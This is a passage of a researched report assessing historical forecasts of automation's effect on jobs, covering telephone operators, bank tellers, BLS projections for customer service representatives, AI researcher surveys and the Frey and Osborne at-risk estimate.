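This success also showed that an earlier forecast was only partly right. In 1969 the engineer John Pierce had called speech recognition futile because understanding speech required human knowledge and experience. Wilpon agreed that even in 1994 no machine could transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer. But Pierce had missed that a machine with a tiny vocabulary could still do a large part of some jobs.

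Although the technology worked, the job cuts fell behind schedule. By August 1993 AT&T had eliminated only about 900 positions, and about 70 percent of the people affected had found other jobs in the company. *Nation Gets New Jobless* (1993), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, reported that AT&T now expected the first round of office closures to eliminate 2,000 jobs instead of up to 6,000. At the same time the company announced a second round, to cut 3,000 to 4,000 of its 17,000 operators by early 1995. In June 1994 a spokesman told the Virginian-Pilot that AT&T was "somewhere in the middle of that process" (Mayfield, *AT&T May Close Norfolk Center*, 1994).

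If AT&T completed both rounds, it cut 5,000 to 6,000 jobs, near the top of its original range and a few months late. If the second round fell short as the first had, the company may have cut fewer jobs than even the bottom of that range.

The planned cuts also roughly continued an existing trend. AT&T had employed more than 26,000 operators in 1986, according to CWA's *Operators Still a Human Voice in Changing Telecom World*, so it had already shed about 8,000 in six years without a national speech-recognition system. At that pace it would have lost about 3,700 more by December 1994. A forecast that only extended the trend would therefore have fallen within AT&T's own range.

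Over a longer period the plan greatly understated the decline. By the early 2000s AT&T had about 2,000 operators, nearly 90 percent fewer than in 1992. No single series covers every kind of operator, but all three groups below shrank:

| Group | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Union operators | 110,000 (before 1984) | 24,314 (October 2000) |
| AT&T operators | 18,000 (1992) | about 2,000 (early 2000s) |
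| Switchboard operators | 172,000 (1982) | about 68,000 (2019 or later) |

The last figure comes from Gizmodo and may not use the same definition as the BLS count for 1982.

Speech recognition was only one cause. In 1993 AT&T pointed out that more callers were dialling direct or using calling cards. When the company was laying off its last operators in Connecticut, The Day's *Hello?* (2013) also blamed mobile phones and the internet. In the early 2000s Larry Cohen, a CWA vice-president, said of completing calls and looking up numbers: "As far ahead as we can see, these functions will remain". But in 2016 AT&T told Washington's state regulator, the UTC, that it was ending collect, third-party and person-to-person calls because demand was low. AT&T had installed speech recognition to handle these and other calls.

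### Cash machines and the teller forecasts

US banks introduced cash machines in the 1970s, and Hunt and Hunt observed that by 1986 many people were ready to list tellers as a declining occupation. Leontief and Duchin projected a fall of 18.2 percent between 1982 and 1995, from 494,000 tellers to 404,000. BLS projected a rise of 28.6 percent, from 539,000 to 693,000. It allowed for falling staffing ratios but expected them to remove only 3.9 percent of the 1982 jobs.

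Hunt and Hunt declined to make a forecast for tellers. They called the outlook "extremely cloudy" because customers used cash machines mostly for withdrawals, and nobody knew whether or when they would give up dealing with a person. Their view can't be scored as right or wrong. It was a reasonable response to two forecasts that differed by 47 percentage points, but it would not have helped a bank decide how many tellers to train.

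The best-known account of what happened next comes from the economist James Bessen, whose findings Autor (2015) summarised in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*. The number of US cash machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet teller jobs increased from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

Bessen argues that cash machines let banks run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Tellers also spent less of their time counting cash and more of it selling loans, credit cards and other services.

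These figures explain why teller jobs did not collapse, but not why they increased. If each branch has a third fewer tellers and there are 40 percent more branches, the total is

(1 − 1/3) × 1.4 = 0.93,

or 7 percent fewer tellers than before. Branches would have had to increase by half to cancel the loss completely. The calculation is rough, because both percentages are rounded and one covers only urban branches. Cheaper branches weren't the only reason for the expansion either, since deregulation had also made it easier for banks to open them.

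Both numerical forecasts for 1995 were probably wrong. BLS expected the number of tellers to grow by more than a quarter in 13 years, but Autor's figures show growth of only 10 percent in 30 years. Leontief and Duchin expected the number to fall by nearly a fifth, but there were still about 550,000 tellers in 2010. Autor gives no figure for 1995, so one of the forecasts could still have been right if the number temporarily peaked or dipped around then.

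### How the end date changes the story

People often cite bank tellers as proof that automation need not reduce employment in an occupation, and employment counts through 2010 support this. However, BLS's August 2026 table lists only 339,200 tellers for 2025.

| Period | Tellers at start | Tellers at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2010 | 500,000 | 550,000 | +10% |
| 2010–2025 | 550,000 | 339,200 | −38% |
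| 1980–2025 | 500,000 | 339,200 | −32% |

The figures come from different sources, but a difference in definition is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 200,000 jobs.

Even in 2010, the claim that teller employment had withstood automation depended on counting jobs instead of their share of employment. Tellers fell from about 0.5 percent of all US jobs in 1980 to about 0.4 percent in 2010. A 1980 forecast that assumed a constant share would therefore have given about 700,000 tellers for 2010, roughly 150,000 too many.

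The most likely cause of the later fall in teller jobs is online and mobile banking. Cash machines saved customers a wait at the counter, but people who pay bills and deposit cheques by phone rarely need to visit a branch at all. With fewer visitors, a bank has less reason to keep its branches open. Bessen's mechanism then works in reverse, because each closure eliminates all the teller jobs at that branch.

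Banks can lose jobs because of technology or because mergers close branches, and job counts alone can't separate the two causes. *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* examined a decade of falling bank employment and found that technology explained the fall only at large banks and that acquisitions explained very little of it.

Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch from early on, but banks opened more branches, which made up for most of the loss. The later decline in teller jobs could have happened even if banks had installed no more cash machines after 2010, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the machines destroyed those jobs after a long delay. Autor himself warned against treating tellers as a typical case.

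### Why the two jobs fared differently

Connecting calls was most of an operator's job, so an automatic exchange could remove most of the work at once. Speech recognition then took over many of the remaining calls. Cash machines mainly handled withdrawals, so tellers still handled customers' other business and had more time to sell bank products.

Demand grew in both industries, but it protected jobs only while the extra business still required workers. In Connecticut, the number of operators rose for years along with telephone use, to a peak of 5,000 to 6,000. Once callers could dial for themselves, most extra calls needed no operator. New bank branches still needed tellers, even if fewer than older branches had, but growth protected teller jobs less once customers no longer had to visit a branch.

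Control over automation also differed between the two industries. AT&T could convert a whole city's exchanges, and callers there then had to dial for themselves. Each bank made its own decisions about machines and staff, and its customers could still use the counter. Because one company controlled the conversion of telephone exchanges, the change was abrupt wherever it happened, but AT&T took decades to convert its whole network. A forecast that operators' jobs were about to disappear could therefore be right for one city and decades too early for the country.

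## Official US job projections

The 1983 projections for operators and tellers were a few lines in a table covering hundreds of occupations, so judging the current Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projection for customer service representatives requires a longer record. BLS has published numerical projections for occupations since the 1960s and later checked many of them. There are few rival projections to compare them with, and BLS notes that every similar set derives in some way from its own.

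The projections support the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a government careers guide. Before 1960, analysts based the Handbook's outlooks on informed judgement rather than a formal set of numbers, as Rosenthal explained in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999).

### How BLS makes a projection

BLS starts with the whole economy and works down to single occupations. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, a review for the Philadelphia Fed, describes the main steps:

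1. BLS projects the population, the share of people who will be in the labour force, and total economic output.
2. It projects what consumers will buy from each industry, along with exports and imports.
3. From these it derives each industry's output, then multiplies by the labour needed for each unit of output. The result is the industry's employment.
4. It divides each industry's workers among occupations, using a table of staffing ratios called the National Employment Matrix.

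BLS analysts also adjust the staffing ratios where they expect a change that past data would miss. The jobs in an occupation are then the sum, over all industries, of

output × workers per unit of output × staffing ratio.

In scheduled air transport, for example, reservation and ticket agents were 13.9 percent of workers in 2019. Suppose the industry employs 500,000 people, 69,500 of them agents, and BLS expects output to grow by 20 percent and the labour needed per unit of output to fall by 5 percent. Employment would then rise to 500,000 × 1.2 × 0.95 = 570,000. With the same staffing ratio, there would be about 79,200 agents, 14 percent more than before. If an analyst expects online booking to lower the ratio to 10 percent, that judgement alone changes the projection to 57,000 agents, 18 percent fewer than the original 69,500.

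Technology enters the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections mainly through workers per unit of output and staffing ratios. Historical trends already reflect older technologies. For newer ones, BLS relies on its analysts and publishes their reasons. In the 2024–34 projections, it lowered the staffing ratio for computer user support specialists because employers find that chatbots and similar tools handle most of their users' problems.

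*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) describes two earlier judgements of this kind. In the early 2000s, BLS analysts expected digital cameras to displace film, although the job counts for photographic process workers did not yet show a decline. They projected that the occupation would shrink by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. BLS presents this as an example of its method working, and extrapolating from past job counts would have missed the decline. But the occupation shrank by 67 percent, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800, almost three times the projected fall.

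BLS also chose not to lower its projections for truck drivers, even though many people in the 2010s expected self-driving trucks to replace them. It thought that regulation and safety concerns would hold the technology back for years. Jobs for heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

### What the official evaluations found

BLS has published comparable results for five rounds of projections:

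| Round | Direction right | Average growth, projected | Average growth, actual | Detailed occupations where BLS was closer | Detailed occupations where the naive forecast was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 82% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 439 | 320 |
| 2006–16 | 78% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 461 | 298 |
| 2008–18 | 78% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 413 | 324 |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 432 | 316 |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 475 | 345 |

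The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported that its 2002–12 projections got the direction of change right 84 percent of the time. In the latest round, it scored 86 percent, but always guessing growth would have been right for 18 of the 22 major occupational groups, or 82 percent. This comparison is loose because the 86 percent may cover finer groupings. In the Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026), Fee and Dunne attribute part of the latest score to a new way of matching old and new occupation codes.

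A harder test is whether BLS can identify the occupations that will grow faster than the economy as a whole. BLS reports that it did so correctly 58 percent of the time for 2004–14 and 57 percent for 2006–16. The rate fell to 52 percent for 2008–18. BLS reported a higher rate of 67 percent for 2012–22, but by then it was scoring occupational groups.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) overestimated average growth in three rounds and underestimated it in the next two. It blamed the earlier errors on the recession of 2007–09, since its projections assume full employment in the end year. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) distinguishes a forecast, which tries to predict the outcome, from a projection, which describes what should follow from stated assumptions. That is a fair defence against complaints about recessions, but a less satisfactory one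 for technology, because the projections also assume steady technological progress. If AI spreads much faster than past technologies did, the projections could be badly wrong about jobs, and mislead school-leavers choosing careers, without BLS having made a mistake by its own standard.

Comparing shares of employment removes most of the error that comes from the business cycle. The naive forecast holds each occupation's share constant, so its total error equals the actual change in the mix of jobs. BLS beat it for 56 to 61 percent of detailed occupations in every round, but usually not by much. For 2014–24, the rises and falls in the shares of all detailed occupations add up to 21.1 percentage points. The BLS error was 19.6 points, 7 percent smaller. In the other four rounds, it was 4 to 13 percent smaller than the naive forecast's error.

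BLS did better on office and administrative support, the group that includes customer service representatives, tellers and secretaries. In 2014–24 the naive forecast missed the group's share of jobs by 2.07 percentage points and BLS missed it by 1.44. The share had long been declining, so BLS apparently foresaw about 0.63 points of a 2.07-point fall, or 30 percent. A similar calculation for 2012–22 gives 28 percent. BLS also beat the naive forecast for this group in the three earlier rounds, by between 2 and 11 percent, but those results aren't directly comparable because in those rounds BLS added up the errors for each occupation within the group.

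BLS did not evaluate its occupational projections for 2006, 2008 and 2010 because the occupational classification had changed too much. In 1999, Rosenthal, whose own office at BLS made the projections, reviewed 50 years of them. Rosenthal concluded that they had captured broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate as the office's methods grew more elaborate.

### Tests by outsiders

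Atalay compared BLS projections with actual changes in occupations' shares of the workforce. The projections accounted for 16.3 percent of the variation in growth between occupations in the 2000s and 25.6 percent between 2010 and 2019. A forecaster can score well on this measure by ranking occupations accurately, even if every projected change is too small. The results suggest that BLS has useful information about which jobs will do better than others, though its projections don't account for most of the differences.

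Fee and Dunne ran a harder test, applying the national projections for 2014–24 to 647 occupations in 36 states. They compared the results with the states' own projections and with a simple trend from the previous five years. The national projections missed actual growth by an average of 28.2 percentage points, against 28.5 for the states' projections and 34.7 for the trend. They predicted the direction of change correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Employment in one occupation in one state is bound to fluctuate more than the national total, so these errors are a poor measure of national accuracy. The ranking is more informative, because BLS's method was clearly more accurate than the five-year trend.

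Maxime Massenkoff, an economist who now works for the AI company Anthropic, ran the longest test, using Handbook outlooks he collected from the 1940s to the 1990s. The third of jobs with the best outlooks grew by 57 percent over two decades, while the third with the worst grew by 12 percent, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the NPR podcast The Indicator from Planet Money. A young person who followed the Handbook would therefore have done well on average. But occupations with poor outlooks usually grew slowly and seldom disappeared.

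Massenkoff found that existing trends accounted for much of the Handbook's success, and that the Handbook did only slightly better than a projection of those trends when the two were compared directly. Some of its judgements went beyond trends, such as a weaker outlook for barbers when long hair became fashionable in the 1970s. Others look poor in hindsight. In the 1940s the Handbook predicted that a decline in telegraph operators would "probably not be sharp enough to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs". The podcast's hosts called that a miss, although the outlook included no number to check.

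The same episode shows how easily a score can change when people repeat it. A BLS economist reportedly said that, in the agency's latest evaluation, it got the direction of change right almost 70 percent of the time. The published figure is 86 percent. The figure closest to the economist's is the 67 percent for 2012–22, which instead measures how often the agency correctly projected whether a group would grow faster than the economy.

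While Massenkoff's test is mainly about ranking, Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, looked at the size of changes. Heppner found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In the most extreme example, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, when BLS had projected 23 percent. BLS also got the direction right but underestimated the change for photographic process workers and the office support group.

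Doubling every BLS projection to correct for this would be a mistake, though. If BLS had projected every change in share for 2014–24 in the right direction but at half its size, its total error would have been 50 percent of the naive forecast's. It was actually 93 percent. Many occupations must therefore have gained share when BLS expected them to lose it, or the reverse, and doubling those projections would make them worse.

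### Telemarketers and ticket agents

Two service occupations show how large the errors can be when a job is already in decline. Handel's Bureau of Labor Statistics article gives the figures:

| | Actual, 1999–2009 | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| All jobs | +10.5% | +10.1% | +6.6% |

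BLS expected the number of reservation and ticket agents to increase from 168,300 to 181,900, but by 2018 there were 133,700. Ticket agents and telemarketers had each lost more than a third of their jobs in the decade to 2009, yet BLS projected a recovery for ticket agents and a much gentler decline for telemarketers. If both occupations had shrunk by the same percentages again, there would have been about 108,000 ticket agents and 216,000 telemarketers in 2018. Both figures are wrong, but they are closer than the BLS projections. The comparison slightly favors the trend, as it did for customer service representatives, because the trend uses 2009 figures that BLS did not yet have.

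The official naive forecast, which assumes that each occupation keeps a constant share of employment, is much easier to beat here. It would have predicted about 185,000 ticket agents and 376,000 telemarketers. The BLS projections were closer for both occupations, including the one where BLS got the direction of change wrong. When an occupation is shrinking, a scorer should also compare the projection with the recent trend.

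Two years later, in 2010, BLS became more optimistic about telemarketers, Atalay notes, projecting 7 percent growth over the following decade. Their number then fell by almost half. For 2019–29, BLS again projected a modest decline for telemarketers, of 14.2 percent, and a 2.9 percent decline for ticket agents. Frey and Osborne have argued that BLS projections lag behind technology. Handel was sceptical of predictions of mass job loss, but thought it important to note cases where BLS had underestimated change but kept projecting gradual change.

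Modern AI is not needed to explain either decline. Handel placed both jobs among those that earlier computing had probably already affected. The errors do not show up in broader totals. BLS projected that the 27 occupations Handel took from writings on automation would grow by 7.8 percent, and they grew by 7.5 percent. Its projections were too high for telemarketers, ticket agents and shop assistants, and too low for warehouse labourers, fast-food staff and customer service representatives.

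### Customer service representatives: from growth to decline

BLS underestimated the growth of customer service representatives between 2008 and 2018, as the worked example showed. It has since switched to projecting a decline:

| Round | Jobs at start | Projected jobs at end | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 2,252,400 | 2,651,900 | +17.7% |
| 2010–20 | – | – | +15% |
| 2019–29 | 3,018,800 | 2,959,800 | −2.0% |
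| 2024–34 | about 2.8 million | about 2.6 million | −5.5% |
| 2025–35 | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% |

Customer service representatives were also on the BLS list of occupations with the largest projected declines for 2020–30, according to *Being Automated or Not?* (2022). The study used machine learning to estimate their automation risk at below 50 percent, and it suggested that falling demand might explain the projected decline.

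The 2019–29 projection correctly showed a decline in customer service representatives, even though the occupation was still near its peak and a simple trend would have pointed upwards. But the projected decline was far too small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 352,800 fewer representatives in 2025 than in 2019, a fall of 11.7 percent and six times the loss it had projected for the full ten years. The occupation would have to regain about 294,000 jobs in four years to meet the projection for 2029. If it instead declines steadily along the path of the newest projection, there will be about 2.61 million jobs in 2029, and the 2019–29 figure will be 13 percent too high.

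A weak economy can't explain the shortfall, because total employment reached 170.3 million in 2025, already more than the 168.8 million BLS had projected for 2029. The occupation's share of all jobs fell from 1.85 to 1.57 percent.

The 2019 and 2025 counts are largely comparable. Both come from the National Employment Matrix, include the self-employed, and use the same code in the 2018 classification. The main weakness is that BLS made the 2019 estimate while switching to that classification, when its survey still pooled answers coded under the old one. But there is no obvious break between the 2018 count of 2,972,600, which used the old codes, and the 2019 count of 3,018,800. A problem with the switch would have to be very large to produce a fall of 350,000.

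The most recent part of the fall was fast. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects a loss of 153,700 jobs, or 5.5 percent, over the decade, which implies about 2.8 million jobs in 2024. By the next round of projections, the count was down to 2,666,000. Allowing for rounding, between two-thirds and all of the decade's projected loss had happened within a year. This drop agrees closely with the 4.8 percent loss in the employer survey between May 2024 and May 2025, but it is not independent confirmation, because BLS builds the projections data on the same survey. Neither count can show whether AI was the cause.

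BLS then projected almost the same percentage decline again, from the new and lower starting point.

### How BLS allows for AI

BLS treats AI much as it treated earlier technologies. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster by the BLS staff who make the projections, explains how they added generative AI to the 2024–34 round. They used published exposure scores to find the occupations that AI was most likely to affect, then considered for each one whether AI would raise workers' productivity, replace some workers, or create extra demand for their services. Finally, they made conservative changes to the staffing ratios.

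The staff reasoned that chatbots would sort customer service enquiries by topic and difficulty and leave the harder ones to human representatives, rather than take over the job. Each representative could then serve more customers, so companies might need fewer representatives even as the number of customers grew.

Their caution is based on past experience. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* accepts that new technologies have displaced workers, but says this "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect". The forecasts for office automation and for AT&T's operators give that view some support. But BLS's own record with telemarketers and photographic process workers suggests that once a decline is under way, it can go much faster than BLS projects.

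By August 2026 BLS was less sure that the past was a good guide. Its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, published with the 2025–35 round, still assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and calls for convincing evidence before analysts make an adjustment. But it acknowledges that AI might raise that pace. The research behind the projections now covers AI agents as well as language models, and BLS issues new projections every year partly to take in new evidence.

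BLS projections can change substantially from one year to the next. The projected decline in employment for general secretaries and administrative assistants grew from 1.6 percent for 2024–34 to 6.0 percent for 2025–35. BLS did not publish how much of that revision was due to AI. The projected decline for customer service representatives barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.3 percent, even though employment in the occupation fell steeply between the two projections.

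The newest projection therefore requires the decline to slow down. The occupation shrank by about 2 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, but BLS expects it to shrink by about half a percent a year from now on. Two simple rules give very different results for 2035:

| Method | Customer service representatives in 2035 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant share of all jobs | 2.76 million | +3% |
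| BLS projection | 2.52 million | −5% |
| Same yearly rate of decline as in 2019–25 | 2.17 million | −19% |

Fee and Dunne found that short trends were less accurate than BLS projections on average, and the pandemic distorted the labour market in the middle of the 2019–25 trend. But trends were more accurate than BLS for telemarketers and ticket agents, the two telephone-based jobs that were already shrinking. At the 2019–25 rate, the occupation would fall to BLS's 2035 level by about 2028, so it should take less than ten years to see which forecast is closer.

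## Researchers' estimates of what machines could do

When BLS changes a staffing ratio to allow for AI, its analysts are judging how much of a job employers will hand over to machines. Computer scientists and economists have often asked the simpler question of what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Some forecast when machines would be able to do particular tasks, and others estimated how many jobs were at risk of automation. People have often read both as forecasts of job losses.

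### Simon and Kurzweil

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the boldest of the early forecasts. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", which includes answering customers. His forecast was at least four decades early. By the 1985 deadline, AT&T's engineers were still years away from a machine that could reliably pick one of five spoken choices out of a caller's sentence.

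But Simon did not expect mass unemployment. He argued that even if machines could do everything, people would still do the work at which they were relatively best. His prediction that people would have jobs could therefore be right even if his predictions about machines were badly wrong.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 most routine business transactions, such as purchases and travel reservations, would take place between a person and a "virtual personality", often with an animated face. This was a forecast about adoption, but it also assumed that machines would be able to hold such conversations. By 2009 people were booking flights and paying bills without speaking to anyone, but they did so by filling in forms on websites. The machines that talked, mostly on company phone lines, could handle only a narrow range of requests. Kurzweil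 was right about the move to self-service, but his forecast of conversational machines was more than a decade early.

Job losses turned out not to depend much on whether machines could hold a conversation. The number of jobs for reservation and ticket agents fell by over a third in the decade to 2009, even though no virtual personality had replaced them.

### Telephone banking in the surveys of AI researchers

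Surveys of AI researchers are easier to score, because they ask many people about one defined task and repeat the question years later. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking about 32 such tasks. One task, close to the work of a call-centre agent, was to provide phone banking as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". This included handling one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website.

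A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to, whether or not any bank used the system.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. For phone banking, a question only 31 people answered, that year was 2024, or 8.2 years after the survey.

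The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Half the respondents named the year in which a task would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The two versions should produce the same dates, but the second usually produced later ones. Levermore (2023), who scored the forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, used only the first version. In that version, the median respondent gave phone banking a 10 percent chance of being feasible within 3 years, 50 percent within 6 and 90 percent within 10. The survey supports a middle date for phone banking of either 2022 or 2024, depending on which answers are used.

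The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 and again in autumn 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all the questions the same and had 738 responses. The writer Scott Alexander compared the first two rounds:

| Survey round | Median date for phone banking | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2022 | 6 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 5 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date moved back by five years. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had no detailed model of progress and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. An estimate of five or six years suggests that a problem is hard but not hopeless, whether it is given in 2016 or 2022. Across all the tasks, the median date moved back by three years, which is about halfway between keeping a fixed date and always answering "in six years".

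After the release of ChatGPT, researchers began to give earlier dates rather than later ones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and received about 250 answers for each task. The estimates for phone banking were about 1.2 years earlier than in 2022, a difference that could be due to chance. Those for retail salespeople were 3.5 years earlier, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2016, researchers had expected machines to be able to do that job by 2031.

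One reason researchers were too optimistic about phone banking may be that they expected machines to do the whole job about as soon as its parts. In 2016 they estimated that machines would take 7.8 years to transcribe accented speech in a noisy place, 7.2 years to answer simple factual questions better than an expert, and 9 years to read text aloud like a voice actor. Their estimate for the whole job was 8.2 years. But an operator needs most of those skills together, as well as access to accounts and the judgement to deal with unusual requests. Alexander dates human-level transcription and the factual questions to 2022, but by early 2023 he and Levermore both judged that no machine could yet do phone banking as well as a person.

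### How good the researchers' dates were overall

Levermore gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21, a little better than guessing. Multiplying or dividing the time until each predicted date by 1.5 would have made the score worse.

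Phone banking shows how rough the scoring was. Levermore looked 5.5 years ahead, just short of the six-year median for phone banking, and rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had given. The phone banking forecast therefore counted as 10 percent. Because machines had not yet achieved the task, the penalty was only 0.1² = 0.01, close to perfect. A straight line between the respondents' 10 and 50 percent dates would have given about 43 percent and a penalty of 0.19.

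The date of scoring also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) compared the 2016 forecasts with what AI had achieved by January 2022. They simulated 10,000 possible outcomes, using the probability of success that respondents had given each task. About 95 percent of the simulations had at least as many successes as had actually occurred, so the forecasts looked too optimistic. Thirteen months later, Levermore estimated that respondents had expected about 9 successes and counted 10, so the forecasts looked about right. The two tests used different judges and methods, but Alexander dates six of the milestones to 2022 alone.

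The 2022 respondents made the opposite error, predicting several milestones too late. ChatGPT appeared about three months after their survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, at once met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between 4 and 10 years. They also gave future dates for tasks that machines had already done, such as beating champions at poker. The correlation between the order in which they expected machines to master tasks and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. This evidence suggests that researchers expected machines to do a complete service job too soon but underestimated how quickly they would acquire several of the language skills it requires.

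Answers in these surveys depend heavily on whether the question was about tasks or occupations, which matters when quoting them about jobs. In 2023 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

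### What service agents achieve on current tests

In 2024 the software company Sierra published tau-bench, a test that simulates customer service. One language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return part of an order or change a flight. The agent being tested has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state, so an agent that refunds the wrong item fails even if it was pleasant to the customer.

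Sierra also measured reliability by checking how often an agent succeeds at the same task in all of several attempts. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, with independent failures, will succeed in all eight of eight attempts only about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). This matters to a company with a million contacts a year because it gets the same requests repeatedly. When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, it succeeded in all eight attempts less than a quarter of the time.

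Scores then rose quickly. A second version, tau²-bench, added technical support for phone customers, who had to do some steps on their own devices. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7 percent of these telecoms tasks.

Two later extensions, both much harder, are closer to the researchers' question about phone banking. In the first, Sierra's researchers had agents talk to the simulated customers aloud. In early 2026 the best voice systems completed about a quarter to two-fifths of the tasks under realistic conditions, with noise and varied accents, while a strong model working in text completed about 85 percent. The second put agents in a bank's support department with some 700 documents to search, and the best models of the time settled about a quarter of the requests. Models have improved since, so these scores are a minimum for what machines can do now.

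These tests also leave out part of what the researchers had in mind. Simulated customers do not get annoyed, or if they do, their annoyance does not lower the agent's score.

| Forecast | Target date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: any human work | 1985 | At least four decades early |
| Kurzweil, 1999: most routine transactions by virtual personality | 2009 | Over a decade early on conversation |
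| Researchers, 2016: phone banking | 2022 or 2024 | Early, probably by at least two years |
| Researchers, 2022: phone banking | 2027 | Plausible, not yet due |

The verdict on the 2016 estimates is the least certain of these. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could have built the system within a year, and nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly when that became true. A generous judge who considered only written support could date feasibility to 2025. The early 2026 results make a date of 2022 or 2024 hard to defend for telephone support.

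### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, the source of the claim that 47 percent of US jobs are at risk, is the best-known at-risk estimate. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstruct the method in four steps:

1. Frey and Osborne chose 70 occupations, out of 702, that they felt confident about judging. At a workshop in Oxford in 2013, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read official descriptions of each job. They labelled it 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They gave 37 occupations a 1.
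2. They described every occupation by nine characteristics from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. These represented three obstacles to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
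3. They trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 labelled jobs how the nine characteristics went with the labels. It then gave all 702 occupations a score between 0 and 1.
4. They called every occupation with a score of 0.7 or more "high risk" and added up the people who worked in them, who made up 47 percent of US employment.

The classifier's output had roughly the form

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*(*x*))),

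where *x* is the list of nine characteristics and *f* is a flexible curve fitted to the 70 examples. A large positive *f* gives a score near 1, and a large negative one a score near 0. The score therefore measures how closely a job resembles those that the workshop labelled automatable. A score of 0.99 does not mean that 99 percent of the people in the job will lose it.

Telemarketers and data entry keyers scored 0.99, bank tellers 0.98 and customer service representatives 0.55. Workshop participants had labelled only data entry keyers by hand, so the other three scores were extrapolations. Customer service representatives fell below the threshold, so the 47 percent figure does not include them.

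The workshop's treatment of social skills may explain the middling score. In a simpler model that Coelli and Borland fitted to the same 70 labels, social perceptiveness lowered the chance of a "1" more than any other characteristic. It was reasonable in 2013 to treat conversation as an obstacle to automation, but it is much less of one for language models. BLS now places customer service representatives in the highest of its four AI exposure groups.

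### How much depended on the labels and the threshold

The roboticists and AI researchers Toby Walsh surveyed in early 2017 were more cautious than the Oxford workshop. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked three groups about the same 70 occupations. On average, 101 robotics experts classed 29 of them as at risk within two decades, 200 AI experts classed 31, and readers of a news website classed 36.5, close to the workshop's 37. Walsh did not retrain the classifier on the experts' labels, so it is unknown how far the 47 percent estimate would have fallen.

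The classifier did not perfectly reproduce the original labels, even though the 70 labelled jobs were supposed to be the easy cases. Walsh reports that it identified 81 percent of the jobs labelled automatable and 94 percent of the others, which works out at about nine disagreements.

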